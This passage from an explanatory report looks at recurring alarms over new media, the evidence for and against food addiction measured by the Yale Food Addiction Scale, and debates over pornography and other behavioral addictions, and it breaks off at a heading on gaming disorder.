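Alarm over television led to large-scale research. A US task force concluded that violence on television was a major contributor to violence in American society. Orben contrasts this with an earlier study by Hilde Himmelweit and colleagues, which found that television neither made children more aggressive nor dominated their lives. Later studies suggested that the effects varied widely and depended on what children watched. A 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's influence simply because the literature lacked "straightforward, statistically validated research".

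Critics claimed that violent video games make players aggressive. In a well-known 2002 experiment, the psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson found that people who had just played a violent game expected characters in unfinished stories to behave more aggressively, which is very different from hitting someone. The American Psychological Association said in 2020 that violent games have a small but reliable association with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but that there is not enough evidence to blame them for violence. Some researchers dispute even the small association. The skeptics therefore have a good case against the most alarming claim, that games turn children into killers, and a weaker one against the claim that games make some children a little more hostile.

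### Why research restarts with each new device

Orben, a psychologist, named her account of these episodes after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a boulder uphill forever. Her cycle begins when a new technology takes up enough of children's time for adults to notice. Many people assume that technology changes society and that society can do little to change technology, so they are quick to link the new device to whatever already worries them about the young, such as delinquency in the 1950s or depression today.

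Politicians then take up the cause. Standing up to a technology company makes a politician look like a defender of children, and is easier than dealing with poverty or underfunded health care. But voters expect evidence, so politicians ask scientists to supply it. Scientists have an incentive to agree to this, because public worry brings them funding, press coverage and prestige.

Orben calls the next stage "wheel reinvention". Researchers first ask whether a device as a whole harms children in general. After some years they find this question too crude and ask which children are affected, by what content, and whether troubled children seek the device out. The Payne Fund studies had already examined in 1933 whether a movie's effects depended on the viewer's age, sex and past experience. Yet early smartphone research again failed to distinguish between kinds of phone use or groups of young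 users.

Research starts over with each new device because researchers have no general theory for applying findings about one device to the next. With a theory of how lost sleep affects children, for example, they could use evidence from late-night radio to make predictions about phones. Without one, a study of radio seems irrelevant once children stop listening to it. Funders make this worse because they mostly pay for work on the current practical problem, and few want to spend years on a general theory of media.

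In the last stage, the evidence comes too late to guide policy. By then the technology is part of daily life and difficult to change. Then a newer technology appears, the public worries about that instead, and the cycle begins again. Orben wants researchers to study specific uses of a technology rather than "screen time", and to state which people, what period and what size of effect they mean.

Orben's argument is mainly about slow and wasteful research, though skeptics often cite this history as a list of false alarms. She writes that if truly harmful technologies have not been invented yet, it is "just a matter of time until they are." The University of Cambridge reports that she and a colleague, Matias, have since argued that science cannot keep up with digital technology. If she is right, the historical argument is somewhat weaker, because an alarm that fades because the public has found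 something new to worry about has not been shown to be false. *Dubious Influences*, a newspaper editorial from the 1940s, similarly noted that people had investigated the cinema and "penny dreadfuls" (cheap sensational fiction) without reaching general agreement for or against them.

### Which alarms to count

Skeptics estimate the chance that a new alarm is right by looking at how often similar alarms were right in the past. Statisticians call the group of similar cases a reference class. The estimate is fair only if people choose the class without regard to how the cases turned out.

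The term "moral panic" makes it hard to judge how often alarms over new products are exaggerated. Sociologists use it for concern out of all proportion to the threat, and Vogrinčič observes that people recognize a moral panic only in retrospect. A list of moral panics therefore includes only exaggerated alarms. Health experts warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and later research confirmed that lead damages children's brains. Critics of tobacco and gambling machines were also right. Nobody calls these episodes panics, so such a list leaves them out.

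A less selective record of alarms might include both mistaken warnings and largely correct ones, as one newspaper item does. The Otago Daily Times' *Thrillers Ruin Children's Teeth* (1950) reports the views of a Melbourne dentist who believed that radio serials and horror films harmed children's teeth by jangling their nerves. He also warned that tobacco and alcohol were making young women unfit to bear children. He overstated the case, but smoking does reduce fertility and endanger pregnancies. Someone who judged him by his views on radio would have ignored his warning about tobacco and alcohol.

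Skeptics can reasonably answer that tobacco and lead are poisons, whereas a social media feed is a medium, like a comic or a radio serial. This distinction is principled, since it does not depend on which alarms proved correct. But gambling is a recognized addiction, even though gambling machines deliver no poison.

At least one of the old alarms about media also looks partly right. Critics blamed Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero takes his own life, for a spate of suicides. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, reviewed 108 papers on media and suicide and found that the great majority support a causal link, especially for news about celebrity suicides. Suicides rise by 8–18% in the month or two after such news, according to Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of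 suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*.

The evidence is weaker for fiction, which is what worried Goethe's critics. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated an 18% increase in suicides (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%), but from only two studies, both of the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*. There were also signs of publication bias, so studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. Still, such an effect could cause deaths while barely changing the audience's average well-being.

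### How the choice changes the starting probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much the reference class matters:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the product is seriously harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the product is not. The odds before the evidence come from the reference class. With so few cases, a sensible way to estimate them is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false alarm to the record. Five false alarms out of five then give a starting probability of 1/7 (14%) rather than zero, or odds of 1 to 6. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 6, a probability of 33%.

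| Reference class | True alarms | Starting probability | After weak evidence (ratio of 3) | After strong evidence (ratio of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, radio, comics, television and video games | 0 of 5 | 14% | 33% | 89% |
| The same five, plus tobacco, leaded petrol and gambling machines | 3 of 8 | 40% | 67% | 97% |
| Tobacco and gambling machines only | 2 of 2 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

The figures are only an illustration, and the lower rows are no fairer than the top one. Tobacco, leaded petrol and gambling machines come to mind because they did so much harm, so picking them also means choosing cases by their outcome. A better method would be to collect every warning about a new product in, say, 50 years of one newspaper and check which were right.

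The top row also depends on counting all five media alarms as false. Counting one as true would double the starting probability to 29%. Whether any of them should count as true depends on what qualifies as serious harm, and on whether serious harm to a few people is enough.

The choice of class matters little when the evidence is strong, but when it is weak, two people can read the same study and disagree about whether the product is probably harmful. This can happen with social media, where much of the research consists of small correlations with several possible explanations. Mike Males, a skeptical commentator, describes the measured effects as "various levels of nothing", and a reader who starts from the top row will find that easier to accept than one who starts from the bottom.

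### Comics and personalized feeds

A personalized feed also differs from older media in ways that might matter. It can change what it shows a particular child based on what held that child's attention a minute earlier, and it need not end. Every reader of a comic book got the same pages and eventually reached the last one, although publishers could use sales figures to learn what readers liked on average.

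Skeptics will recognize this kind of argument. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, thought radio worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Radio did enter the home in a way that cinema did not, but that did not prove it was more harmful. Personalization is also a real difference, but it does not prove greater harm either. Researchers can test its effect by randomly assigning some users to a personalized feed and others to a chronological one. If personalization causes the harm, the first group should fare worse, and the record of comics and radio is a poor guide to whether it will.

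## Is there an addiction to food?

Hall's inpatient trials suggest that people eat more when their food is ultra-processed, but overeating is not the same as addiction. Most researchers test for food addiction with the Yale Food Addiction Scale (YFAS), which adapts the DSM's substance criteria to eating. Its results are the main evidence that food addiction is common, so that claim depends largely on whether the scale measures addiction.

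### How the questionnaire makes a diagnosis

Gearhardt and her colleagues at Yale published the YFAS in 2009 and revised it in 2016 to match DSM-5. The revised version has 35 questions about the past 12 months, with answers from 0 (never) to 7 (every day). The questions are about "certain foods", meaning sweets, salty snacks and other foods high in refined carbohydrate or added fat. *Night eating syndrome subtypes* gives two of the items. One reads, "When I started to eat certain foods, I ate much more than planned." In the other, the person wanted to cut down on certain foods or stop eating them but "just couldn't". One tolerance item is about whether the same amount of food has become less enjoyable, and one withdrawal item is about feeling irritable or sad after cutting down.

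*Food Addiction in Individuals With Overweight and Obesity* explains the scoring. Thirty-three questions cover the eleven DSM-5 symptoms, and the other two cover impairment and distress. Each question has its own threshold, so a symptom counts only if the person reports it often enough. A positive result requires

at least 2 symptoms + significant impairment or distress

Someone who regularly eats more cookies than planned and keeps failing to cut down has two symptoms, but scores positive only if the eating also causes significant distress or interferes with daily life.

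*Food Addiction and Its Impact on Weight-Based Stigma* (2014) describes a survey of Americans and Australians that used the original version of the questionnaire, which required at least three of seven symptoms as well as significant impairment. Of those surveyed, 86% wanted to cut down on certain foods or had tried and failed, but only 12% met the full criteria. Thirteen percent reported significant impairment. Since nobody could meet the criteria without impairment, about 12 in every 13 people who reported it also had enough symptoms. The result therefore depended mostly on whether people said their eating was causing them serious trouble, because the symptom requirement excluded few of those who did.

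### How many people score positive

*Social, clinical, and policy implications of ultra-processed food addiction* (Gearhardt et al., 2023) gives the commonly cited estimate that 14% of adults and 12% of children are addicted to food, based on two systematic reviews covering 281 studies in 36 countries. It points out that the adult rate is close to those for alcohol (14%) and tobacco (18%), and that addiction on this scale would be unprecedented in children.

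The adult figure comes from *Prevalence of food addiction determined by the Yale Food Addiction Scale* (Praxedes, Silva-Júnior and colleagues, 2022), which pooled 272 studies with 269,050 participants, most of them women. Prevalence in the individual studies ranged from 1% to 95%.

| Studies pooled | Share scoring positive |
|---|---|
| All studies | 20% |
| People not seeking treatment | 14% |
| People seeking treatment | 31% |
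| Original YFAS | 24% |
| Original YFAS, short version | 7% |
| Revised YFAS | 21% |
| Revised YFAS, short version | 18% |

The 14% figure is the better guide to the general population, because the 20% figure includes many patients. But the choice of questionnaire can change the result by a factor of three, and averaging hundreds of studies does not remove an error that they share. Praxedes and colleagues also compare their result with rates of tobacco and alcohol *use*, which include people who are not addicted.

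Even a fairly accurate questionnaire can exaggerate how common a condition is. Suppose that 5% of people are really addicted to food, and that the YFAS detects 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. The share scoring positive would be

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

That is the published figure, yet only about a third of the people who scored positive would be addicted. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the true error rates because no accepted diagnosis exists to check the answers against. Proponents have now published a clinical interview for food addiction, which will help, but it is built on the same criteria and so cannot show that those criteria are right.

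### What a positive score measures

People with eating disorders very often score positive on the Yale Food Addiction Scale (YFAS). In binge eating disorder, a person repeatedly eats an unusually large amount in a short time and feels unable to stop. People with bulimia also binge, and then try to compensate, for example by vomiting. *Food Addiction among Female Patients Seeking Treatment for an Eating Disorder* (Fauconnier, Rousselet and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among 195 patients, 93.3% of those with binge eating disorder and 97.6% of those with bulimia scored positive.

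In their meta-analysis, Praxedes and colleagues reported much lower rates, including 48% for diagnosed bulimia, but that figure is almost certainly wrong. Meule (2024), in *On the prevalence of ‘food addiction’ in persons with bulimia nervosa*, found that the meta-analysis had used results for mixed groups. In one study, all 26 people with bulimia scored positive, but the meta-analysis recorded 29.4%, the rate for a sample that also included people who had recovered from bulimia or never had it. The mistake does not affect the 14% for people not seeking treatment.

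The scale also distinguishes poorly between binge-type disorders. *Disentangling binge eating disorder and food addiction* describes positive scores as more common in binge eating disorder than in other eating disorders, but its estimated odds ratio is 1.33 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 2.76), which is compatible with no difference.

However, known eating disorders cannot account for most positive scores in the general population. Gearhardt puts the prevalence of binge-type disorders at about 1%. Even if everyone with such a disorder scored positive, they would account for only one in fourteen positive scores. She concludes that existing diagnoses miss many people who need help. The gap could also mean that the YFAS picks up a lot of ordinary unhappiness about food.

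Results from people with anorexia make the second possibility harder to dismiss. Fauconnier and colleagues found that 61.5% of patients with restrictive anorexia, who severely limit their food and do not regularly binge, scored positive. *Food addiction as a transdiagnostic feature associated with binge-eating symptoms* cites similar rates of about 54% from two other studies. Someone who planned to eat half an apple and ate the whole apple can truthfully report eating more than planned. Hunger can also cause a preoccupation with food, as it did in healthy volunteers on reduced rations in the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944–45. So a person who eats very little ultra-processed food can score positive because of fear of losing control or the effects of restriction.

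Positive scores in people of normal weight are less of a problem for the idea of food addiction, because a person may binge and then exercise or skip meals, just as a heavy drinker may have a healthy liver. *The prevalence of food addiction as assessed by the Yale Food Addiction Scale* (Pursey, Stanwell and colleagues, 2014) put the rate at 11% in people of healthy weight and 25% in those who were overweight or obese. However, 72% of people with obesity in the studies that Praxedes and colleagues pooled did not score positive, which counts against using food addiction as a general explanation of obesity.

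### The comparison with tobacco

Gearhardt does not rely only on the questionnaire. In *Highly processed foods can be considered addictive substances based on established scientific criteria* (2023), she and DiFeliceantonio apply the test that the US Surgeon General used in 1988 to conclude that tobacco is addictive. An earlier Surgeon General's report, in 1964, had called smoking a habit. The 1988 report had three main criteria:

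- people use the substance compulsively
- it affects mood by acting on the brain
- it is reinforcing, so people and animals will work to get more of it

Tolerance and physical dependence were common features of addictive drugs but not among the three main criteria. Gearhardt and DiFeliceantonio add craving as a fourth criterion and argue that foods high in refined carbohydrate and fat meet all four.

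Gearhardt illustrates the unusual mixture of carbohydrate and fat in such foods by comparing an apple with a chocolate bar. Per 100 grams, the apple has about 55 calories from carbohydrate and 1.5 from fat, while the chocolate has 237 from carbohydrate and 266 from fat. On Brunstrom's blend index, the apple scores about 0.05 and the chocolate 0.94. Processing also breaks down the structure of food, so its calories reach the gut faster. Speed matters for drugs, as a cigarette is more addictive than a slow-acting nicotine patch. Almonds are very fatty but cause little trouble. Gearhardt suggests that this is because much of their fat stays inside the cell walls after chewing, and because they contain far more fat than carbohydrate.

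The argument is weaker than the list of criteria suggests. Almost any pleasant food is reinforcing and improves a hungry person's mood, so these criteria hardly distinguish cookies from strawberries. Compulsive use does distinguish them, but much of the evidence for it comes from the YFAS, which names the suspect foods in its instructions and so cannot show that other foods would have produced fewer symptoms. Studies that ask people to rate individual foods are more informative, and they put pizza and chocolate near the top and cucumbers near the bottom.

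### The proposal to the DSM

Gearhardt and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that psychiatrists hold food to a higher standard than other substances. Besides the decision on caffeine, they cite nitrous oxide (laughing gas) use disorder, which also entered the DSM on limited evidence, according to the University of Michigan's *Ultraprocessed food addiction is a public health crisis*. Her co-author Erica LaFata said the bar had been "far lower in other cases".

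The argument from consistency has some merit, but neither caffeine nor nitrous oxide is a close precedent for a full diagnosis. Caffeine use disorder is not a full diagnosis itself, and nitrous oxide has no entry of its own in DSM-5. Clinicians diagnose problems with it under "other (or unknown) substance use disorder", a catch-all category for little-studied drugs. Nobody doubts that nitrous oxide is a drug, whereas the dispute about food is largely about whether a substance is involved at all.

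The American Psychiatric Association has not announced a decision on the proposal to include food addiction in the DSM. In 2021, advocates made a similar request to the World Health Organization, asking it to add the harmful use of foods to ICD-11. Its scientific advisers refused, partly because they feared that the label would cause confusion in clinics and public policy.

The advocates responded by organizing a year of workshops for specialists, and 37 of the 40 participants agreed that "ultra-processed food addiction" is a substance use disorder. Two of the three dissenters thought it was mainly behavioral. The organizers found participants partly through one another's contacts, so the vote shows agreement among people who already worked on food addiction, not among psychiatrists in general. *Ultra-processed food addiction* (Unwin, Wiss and Soto-Mota, 2025) quotes a contributor who expects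 both manuals to add the diagnosis "soon". *Recognizing and Addressing the Addictive Nature of Ultra-Processed Foods* (Gearhardt, 2025) says more cautiously that the manuals "could be updated".

### Food addiction or eating addiction

Johannes Hebebrand, a German psychiatrist, and his colleagues accept that some people eat in ways that resemble addiction, but they deny that food is an addictive substance. In *"Eating addiction", rather than "food addiction", better captures addictive-like eating behavior* (2014), they argue that researchers have not identified any ingredient that acts like a drug in people. They consider the problem a behavioral addiction, like gambling.

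Gearhardt replies that an addictive chemical is not enough to make a product addictive. Eggplants contain nicotine, but people do not become addicted to them, because dose and speed of delivery matter. Researchers also do not know exactly how much nicotine it takes to cause addiction. This is a good answer to the demand for a single addictive ingredient, but it does not make food and tobacco equivalent. Researchers can give an animal pure nicotine, vary the dose and block the effect with another drug. Nobody has produced equally convincing evidence in humans for the ingredients of a doughnut.

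The category of ultra-processed food also doesn't closely match the foods that might be addictive. Gearhardt acknowledges that it includes meat substitutes, which are probably not very addictive, and leaves out homemade cookies, which might be.

Hisham Ziauddeen and Paul Fletcher, psychiatrists at Cambridge, go further than Hebebrand in *Is food addiction a valid and useful concept?* (2013). They argue that the evidence supports neither a clear definition of food addiction nor a distinct brain abnormality, and that much of the case for it rests on animal studies. They accept that something like addiction may occur in a small group, particularly among people who binge, but warn against basing policy on the idea.

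Evidence of withdrawal and tolerance in humans is limited. Gearhardt's 2025 policy brief says that ultra-processed foods create a "physiological dependence", with withdrawal-like symptoms for some people who cut back. But researchers mostly measure these symptoms with questionnaires, and the symptoms have several possible causes. A person who gives up junk food usually eats fewer calories, which can cause irritability and craving. Someone who gives up cola may have caffeine withdrawal. Tolerance is also hard to establish, since people can tire of a food or learn to expect larger portions.

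A DSM-5 diagnosis does not require withdrawal or tolerance, so the lack of evidence for them does not rule out an addiction. But proponents therefore lack the evidence that would most clearly distinguish an effect of the food from a problem with eating.

Whether the problem is called food addiction or eating addiction matters less to the food industry's responsibility than either side tends to suggest. Gambling is a behavioral addiction, yet some gambling machines are much more addictive than a raffle, and governments regulate them. Similarly, even if the addiction is to eating, some food products could make it much worse.

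### Rats that binge on sugar

The best-known evidence that a substance in food can be addictive comes from Bart Hoebel's laboratory at Princeton. Avena, Rada and Hoebel reviewed it in *Evidence for sugar addiction* (2008). Each day the researchers deprived rats of food for 12 hours, then gave them chow and a sugar solution for the next 12. Access began about four hours into the rats' active period, by which time they would normally have eaten. Over several weeks the rats drank more and more of the solution, with a large binge in the first hour of access.

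The researchers then gave the rats naloxone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors and triggers withdrawal in animals dependent on morphine. The rats' teeth chattered, their paws trembled and they behaved more anxiously. Similar signs appeared when the rats went without food or sugar for a day or more. In another experiment, rats pressed a lever for sugar more after two weeks without it than they had before.

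Other rats had sugar and chow around the clock. They drank about as much sugar in 24 hours as the deprived rats did in 12, but spread it out and did not develop the same signs of dependence. The effect therefore required a cycle of deprivation and bingeing, not just sugar. Westwater, Fletcher and Ziauddeen emphasize this in *Sugar addiction* (2016) and conclude that the animal studies do not support the idea that sugar is addictive for people, most of whom can have it whenever they like.

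Intermittent access does not rule out addiction, because it also makes rats drink more alcohol, which is a drug. The schedule may also resemble that of a dieter who eats almost nothing all day and then binges at night. If so, the rats are a better model of binge eating than of ordinary snacking, and strict dieting may help cause the problem.

Two later findings make it hard to generalize from sugar to ultra-processed food. In *Rats that binge eat fat-rich food do not show somatic signs or anxiety associated with opiate-like withdrawal* (2011), Bocarsly, Berner and colleagues did not find the effect with foods that mixed sugar and fat, the combination that Gearhardt considers most addictive. However, when Johnson and Kenny (2010) gave rats almost unlimited access to foods such as bacon and cheesecake, the rats became obese and kept eating even when a light signaled an electric shock. This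 looks like compulsive eating without daily deprivation, but the study does not show which property of the food caused it.

### Treatment, stigma and regulation

If certain foods are addictive, the obvious treatment is to stop eating them, but many eating disorder specialists recommend regular meals and fewer forbidden foods because strict rules can lead to bingeing. Unwin and colleagues report that most participants in several online programs managed to abstain, that their symptoms and well-being improved, and that abstinence did not worsen eating disorder symptoms. These results are encouraging, but people who join an abstinence program are unusually willing to try it, and some would have improved anyway. Unwin and colleagues say that randomized trials are the next step. Gearhardt considers complete abstinence unrealistic or unnecessary for many people and wants research on reducing harm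 instead. She also mentions existing addiction medicines and GLP-1 drugs as possible treatments.

A diagnosis could make it easier to get treatment, and Gearhardt suggests that primary care doctors screen patients with a 13-item version of the YFAS. But if many positive scores are false, routine screening would lead doctors to tell many people that they are addicted when they are not.

Critics worry that the food addiction label would add to the stigma of being fat. Gearhardt cites experiments in which describing overeating as an addiction reduced stigma toward people with obesity, while emphasizing personal responsibility increased it. It is less clear how people would feel about themselves after such a diagnosis.

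Governments can regulate food before psychiatrists agree on whether it is addictive. By 2023, 103 countries had taxed sugary drinks, and Gearhardt cites an average fall of 15% in sales. The harm to health is enough to justify such taxes. Calling a food addictive adds the claim that some buyers cannot easily choose otherwise, which strengthens the case for restricting how companies design and advertise it.

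### The lawsuits

That claim is central to San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu's December 2025 lawsuit against Kraft Heinz, Coca-Cola and other large food makers. According to Mondaq's *California Food Fight*, the complaint applies the Surgeon General's 1988 test to ultra-processed food and alleges that 14–20% of adults and 12–15% of children are functionally addicted. The 20% figure for adults matches the pooled rate that includes patients, so it is not a fair estimate for the public. The complaint also alleges that tobacco companies that had bought food brands applied their research on addiction and the senses to snacks and sodas.

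The city's legal strategy avoids a problem that defeated Bryce Martinez, the Pennsylvania teenager with diabetes. A federal court first ruled against him in August 2025 (Mondaq, *The Rise Of Big Food Litigation*), and by July 2026 it had dismissed the case for good. The court ruled that a correlation between the rise of ultra-processed food and childhood disease is not causation (Zimmerman, 2026, *Food giants defeat lawsuit calling ultraprocessed products addictive*). Martinez had blamed 179 products from 11 companies, and the court held that he had not plausibly shown that any particular product caused his illness, without deciding whether the food was addictive.

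San Francisco is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition. A government can ask a court to order companies to remedy a public nuisance without linking it to one person's injury (National Law Review, 2026, *Ultra-Processed Food Manufacturers Face New Litigation Challenges in California and Beyond*). The case returned to a California state court in April 2026. In August a judge denied the city's request to be reimbursed for the cost of getting it there, but that ruling did not concern the merits of the case (O'Brien, 2026, *Judge denies San Francisco's $83K request in UPF suit*).

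Whether food is addictive matters in court because addiction could be a hidden danger. In 2003 a judge dismissed a suit by parents who blamed McDonald's for their children's obesity, reasoning that everyone knows fast food is fattening. If fast food is also addictive, customers may not know that.

### What would settle it

A withdrawal trial would be most useful for testing the claim that food acts as an addictive substance. Researchers could put heavy consumers of ultra-processed food on caffeine-free diets with equal calories, and randomly assign half to go without ultra-processed food. They would need to disguise the foods as far as possible, since people who expect withdrawal may report it. If symptoms appeared only in the group that went without, followed a predictable course and disappeared when the food returned, dislike of dieting would be a poor explanation. The absence of symptoms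 would count against physical dependence but would not rule out compulsive eating.

To separate food addiction from eating addiction, researchers would have to change the food while keeping the eating pattern the same. They could vary the mixture of fat and carbohydrate, or how fast it reaches the gut, and measure how much effort or money people will spend to get more. The results would support Gearhardt's view if people with high YFAS scores worked much harder for food that combined fat and carbohydrate and reached the gut quickly, even when they were not hungry, and Hebebrand's view if they lost control over almost any food after a period of restriction.

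The case for a separate diagnosis also depends on finding people who score positive for food addiction but have no eating disorder. Interviewers who don't know the scores could assess these people and follow them for several years. A food addiction diagnosis would be useful if it predicted failed attempts to cut down, worsening health or response to treatment better than binge eating, depression and weight do. A trial that randomly assigned these patients to abstinence or standard eating disorder treatment would then show whether they need different care.

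## Are heavy pornography, gaming and social media use addictions?

Researchers have built questionnaires like the Yale Food Addiction Scale for pornography, games and social media, and some critics think it is a mistake to base them on the criteria for drug addiction. The psychologist Joël Billieux and his colleagues argue this in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (2015), where they describe a recipe for discovering a new addiction. Researchers notice that some people do an activity a great deal and assume they are addicted. They write a questionnaire by taking the criteria for drug addiction and replacing the drug with the activity. Then they show that high scorers are more impulsive or anxious than low scorers, as people with drug problems tend to be, and treat this as confirmation.

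Adapted addiction criteria can classify people as dependent on almost any activity they enjoy. In *Argentine tango* (2013), Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney surveyed 1,129 tango dancers and classified 45% as dependent on tango under adapted DSM criteria, but only 7% under another set of addiction criteria. The dancers reported far more benefits than harms.

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2021) made the objection through satire in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*. They reworded items from popular social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends in person, then gave the questionnaire to 807 people and validated it in the usual way. Scores were fairly stable over four weeks and correlated with personality traits in plausible directions. By the scoring rules that social media researchers use, 69% of the sample were addicted to their friends.

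This is a serious problem for any scale that only counts symptoms. Stable scores and plausible correlations can't show that a scale measures a disorder if a scale for a made-up disorder has them too. The satire is a weaker objection to diagnoses that require serious impairment, because few people lose a job or fail at school from spending too much time with friends.

### Gambling as a precedent

Defenders of behavioral addiction reply that the gambling diagnosis started in the same way. The American Psychiatric Association modeled its revised 1987 gambling criteria on those for drug dependence, and these could have been satirized too. Later evidence supported the comparison. People came to clinics with ruinous debts and had repeatedly failed to stop gambling, and twin studies found that some of the same genes raise the risk of both gambling problems and alcohol dependence.

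The reply shows that borrowed criteria can be a good first guess, but not that they are right for games or pornography. Gambling was accepted as an addiction because of evidence that researchers collected after borrowing the criteria, and they have to collect such evidence for each new activity.

Kardefelt-Winther, Billieux and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter definition in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* They require significant harm or distress that impairs a person's life and persists over time. They exclude cases that another disorder explains better and cases in which the person uses the activity to cope with something else. Mark Griffiths objected that many people drink to cope, and that few alcoholics would count as addicted if psychiatrists applied the same exclusions to alcohol. He has a point about coping, because a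 person may start gaming to escape depression and later lose control of the gaming.

### Pornography and the impulse-control label

The World Health Organization has no separate diagnosis for pornography. In ICD-11, heavy use falls under compulsive sexual behavior disorder if it meets the criteria, which Turner, Briken and colleagues (2022), in *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*, set out in full. The person must persistently fail to control intense sexual impulses over an extended period, such as six months, and the failure must show itself in at least one of these ways:

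- sexual activity has become so central that the person neglects health, interests or responsibilities
- the person has made many unsuccessful attempts to cut down
- the person continues despite adverse consequences
- the person continues even when getting little or no satisfaction from it

The pattern must also cause marked distress or significant impairment.

These criteria closely resemble those for an addiction, but ICD-11 classifies the condition as an impulse control disorder, alongside kleptomania. Kraus and colleagues, who explained the decision in 2018 for the WHO's working group, called it conservative because they did not yet know whether the same processes produce and maintain the disorder as in drug use, gambling and gaming. The classification therefore reflects a lack of evidence, and the WHO may change it, much as the American Psychiatric Association reclassified gambling after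 33 years.

The DSM committees were even more cautious, rejecting a proposed "hypersexual disorder" for DSM-5 even though, as Turner and colleagues note, it had done well in a field trial. According to *Online Porn Addiction* (de Alarcón, de la Iglesia and colleagues, 2019), the main reason was a lack of solid epidemiological and brain-imaging data. Opponents also thought the criteria too vague, feared that defendants or prosecutors would misuse the diagnosis in court, and worried about the social consequences of treating an ordinary part of life as a disease.

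Specialists still disagree about the mechanism. Patrick Carnes, who popularized the idea of sex addiction in 1983, compares the problem to gambling and stresses loss of control. Eli Coleman thinks the need to relieve anxiety drives it more than sexual desire does. Treatment hasn't settled the matter. Turner and colleagues consider two kinds of medicine most relevant, antidepressants that doctors also prescribe for obsessive-compulsive disorder and naltrexone, which they also prescribe for alcohol dependence. Few randomized trials have tested either.

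### Moral incongruence

Under ICD-11, distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval of one's own sexual impulses or behavior is not enough for the diagnosis. Turner and colleagues find this requirement in no other diagnosis. Without it, a man who watched pornography twice a month and believed it was a grave sin could be diagnosed with a psychiatric disorder because of that belief, while a man with the same habit and no such belief would not be.

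The exclusion covers distress, but moral belief can also produce the failed attempts to cut down that count toward the diagnosis. Someone who vows never to watch pornography again will fail more often than someone content to watch it twice a month, even if both have the same self-control. A clinician therefore has to ask what limit the person set, as well as how often he broke it.

Joshua Grubbs, an American psychologist who has done much of the research on this problem, calls it moral incongruence. *Quantifying Opponent Process Dynamics in Pornography Use and Masturbation* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as distress over behavior that violates one's own moral or religious values. In *Transgression as Addiction* (2015), Grubbs and colleagues found that religious users were more likely than others to feel addicted to pornography, although they did not watch more of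 it. Moral disapproval accounted for the link, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people watched.

So people who call themselves addicted to pornography can be expressing guilt, but Grubbs does not claim that guilt is the whole explanation. In a later survey of 2,075 American adults, people were more likely to call themselves addicted if they disapproved of pornography, and also if they used it more. A religious person can really lose control, and may notice it sooner than others would. Most of this research is correlational. Some of the association between disapproval and self-reported addiction might arise because people who fail to control a habit come to disapprove of it.

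Estimates of how common the problem is depend on whether researchers count frequency, self-description or symptoms.

| What the researchers counted | Men | Women | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than seven orgasms a week (Germany) | 12.1% | – | Turner and colleagues |
| Agreeing that one is addicted to pornography (US) | 11% | 3% | Turner and colleagues |
| Considering oneself addicted (Australia) | 4.4% | 1.2% | de Alarcón and colleagues |
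| Compulsive sexual behavior disorder by ICD-11 guidelines, past year (Germany) | 3.2% | 1.8% | Turner and colleagues |

The first row doesn't measure control or harm, so someone in a happy new relationship could easily qualify. The last row is the closest to a diagnosis, but it covers every kind of sexual behavior, so the rate for pornography alone should be lower.

Henry and colleagues report that the International Sex Survey put the share of people with problematic pornography use at between 3.2% and 16.6% across 42 countries. Part of this fivefold range reflects which of several questionnaires was used. The survey also relied on volunteers, and people who answer long questionnaires about sex may differ from those who don't. The lower figure is close to the German estimate, while the higher one includes many people who a clinician would probably decide don't need treatment.

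Heavy users often report depression, loneliness and unhappy relationships, but it is unclear whether heavy use causes these problems or results from them. Henry and colleagues cite Samuel Perry's finding that pornography use was less strongly associated with depression and relationship dissatisfaction once he accounted for how often people masturbated. Part of pornography's apparent effect may therefore come from something else, such as the lack of a partner.

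### Two brain studies that disagree

Both sides have looked to neuroscience for support. In *Neural Correlates of Sexual Cue Reactivity* (2014), Valerie Voon and colleagues at Cambridge scanned 19 men with compulsive sexual behavior and 19 without it while they watched explicit videos. The first group showed more activity in three brain regions that respond to drug cues in people with drug addictions. They also reported more desire in response to the videos but no greater liking for them, as some theories of addiction predict.

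Nicole Prause and colleagues (2015) reached the opposite conclusion from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They showed sexual images to 122 men and women, some of whom had problems controlling their viewing, and measured the late positive potential, a response that is larger when a picture has more emotional significance. Drug users typically respond strongly to pictures of their drug, but the people with pornography problems responded less strongly to the sexual images than the other participants did. The paper's title calls the result "inconsistent with 'porn addiction'".

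The neuroscientist Mateusz Gola replied that addiction might weaken the response, because heavy users could have grown tired of ordinary images, as drinkers develop tolerance to alcohol. He and his colleagues later scanned 28 men who were seeking treatment for pornography use and 24 others (*Can Pornography be Addictive?*, 2017). The patients' reward regions responded more strongly than the others' to a signal that an erotic picture was coming, but not to the picture itself. This suggests one way to reconcile the earlier results, since the brain's responses during anticipation and viewing may change in different ways.

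None of these studies is strong evidence, because the samples are small, the methods differ, and a single scan can't show whether the habit changed the brain or the brain difference came first. And if stronger and weaker responses to a picture both count as evidence of addiction, the response can't test whether the habit is an addiction. To test that, researchers would have to say in advance which response addiction predicts, for which kind of cue and at which stage.

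### Gaming disorder

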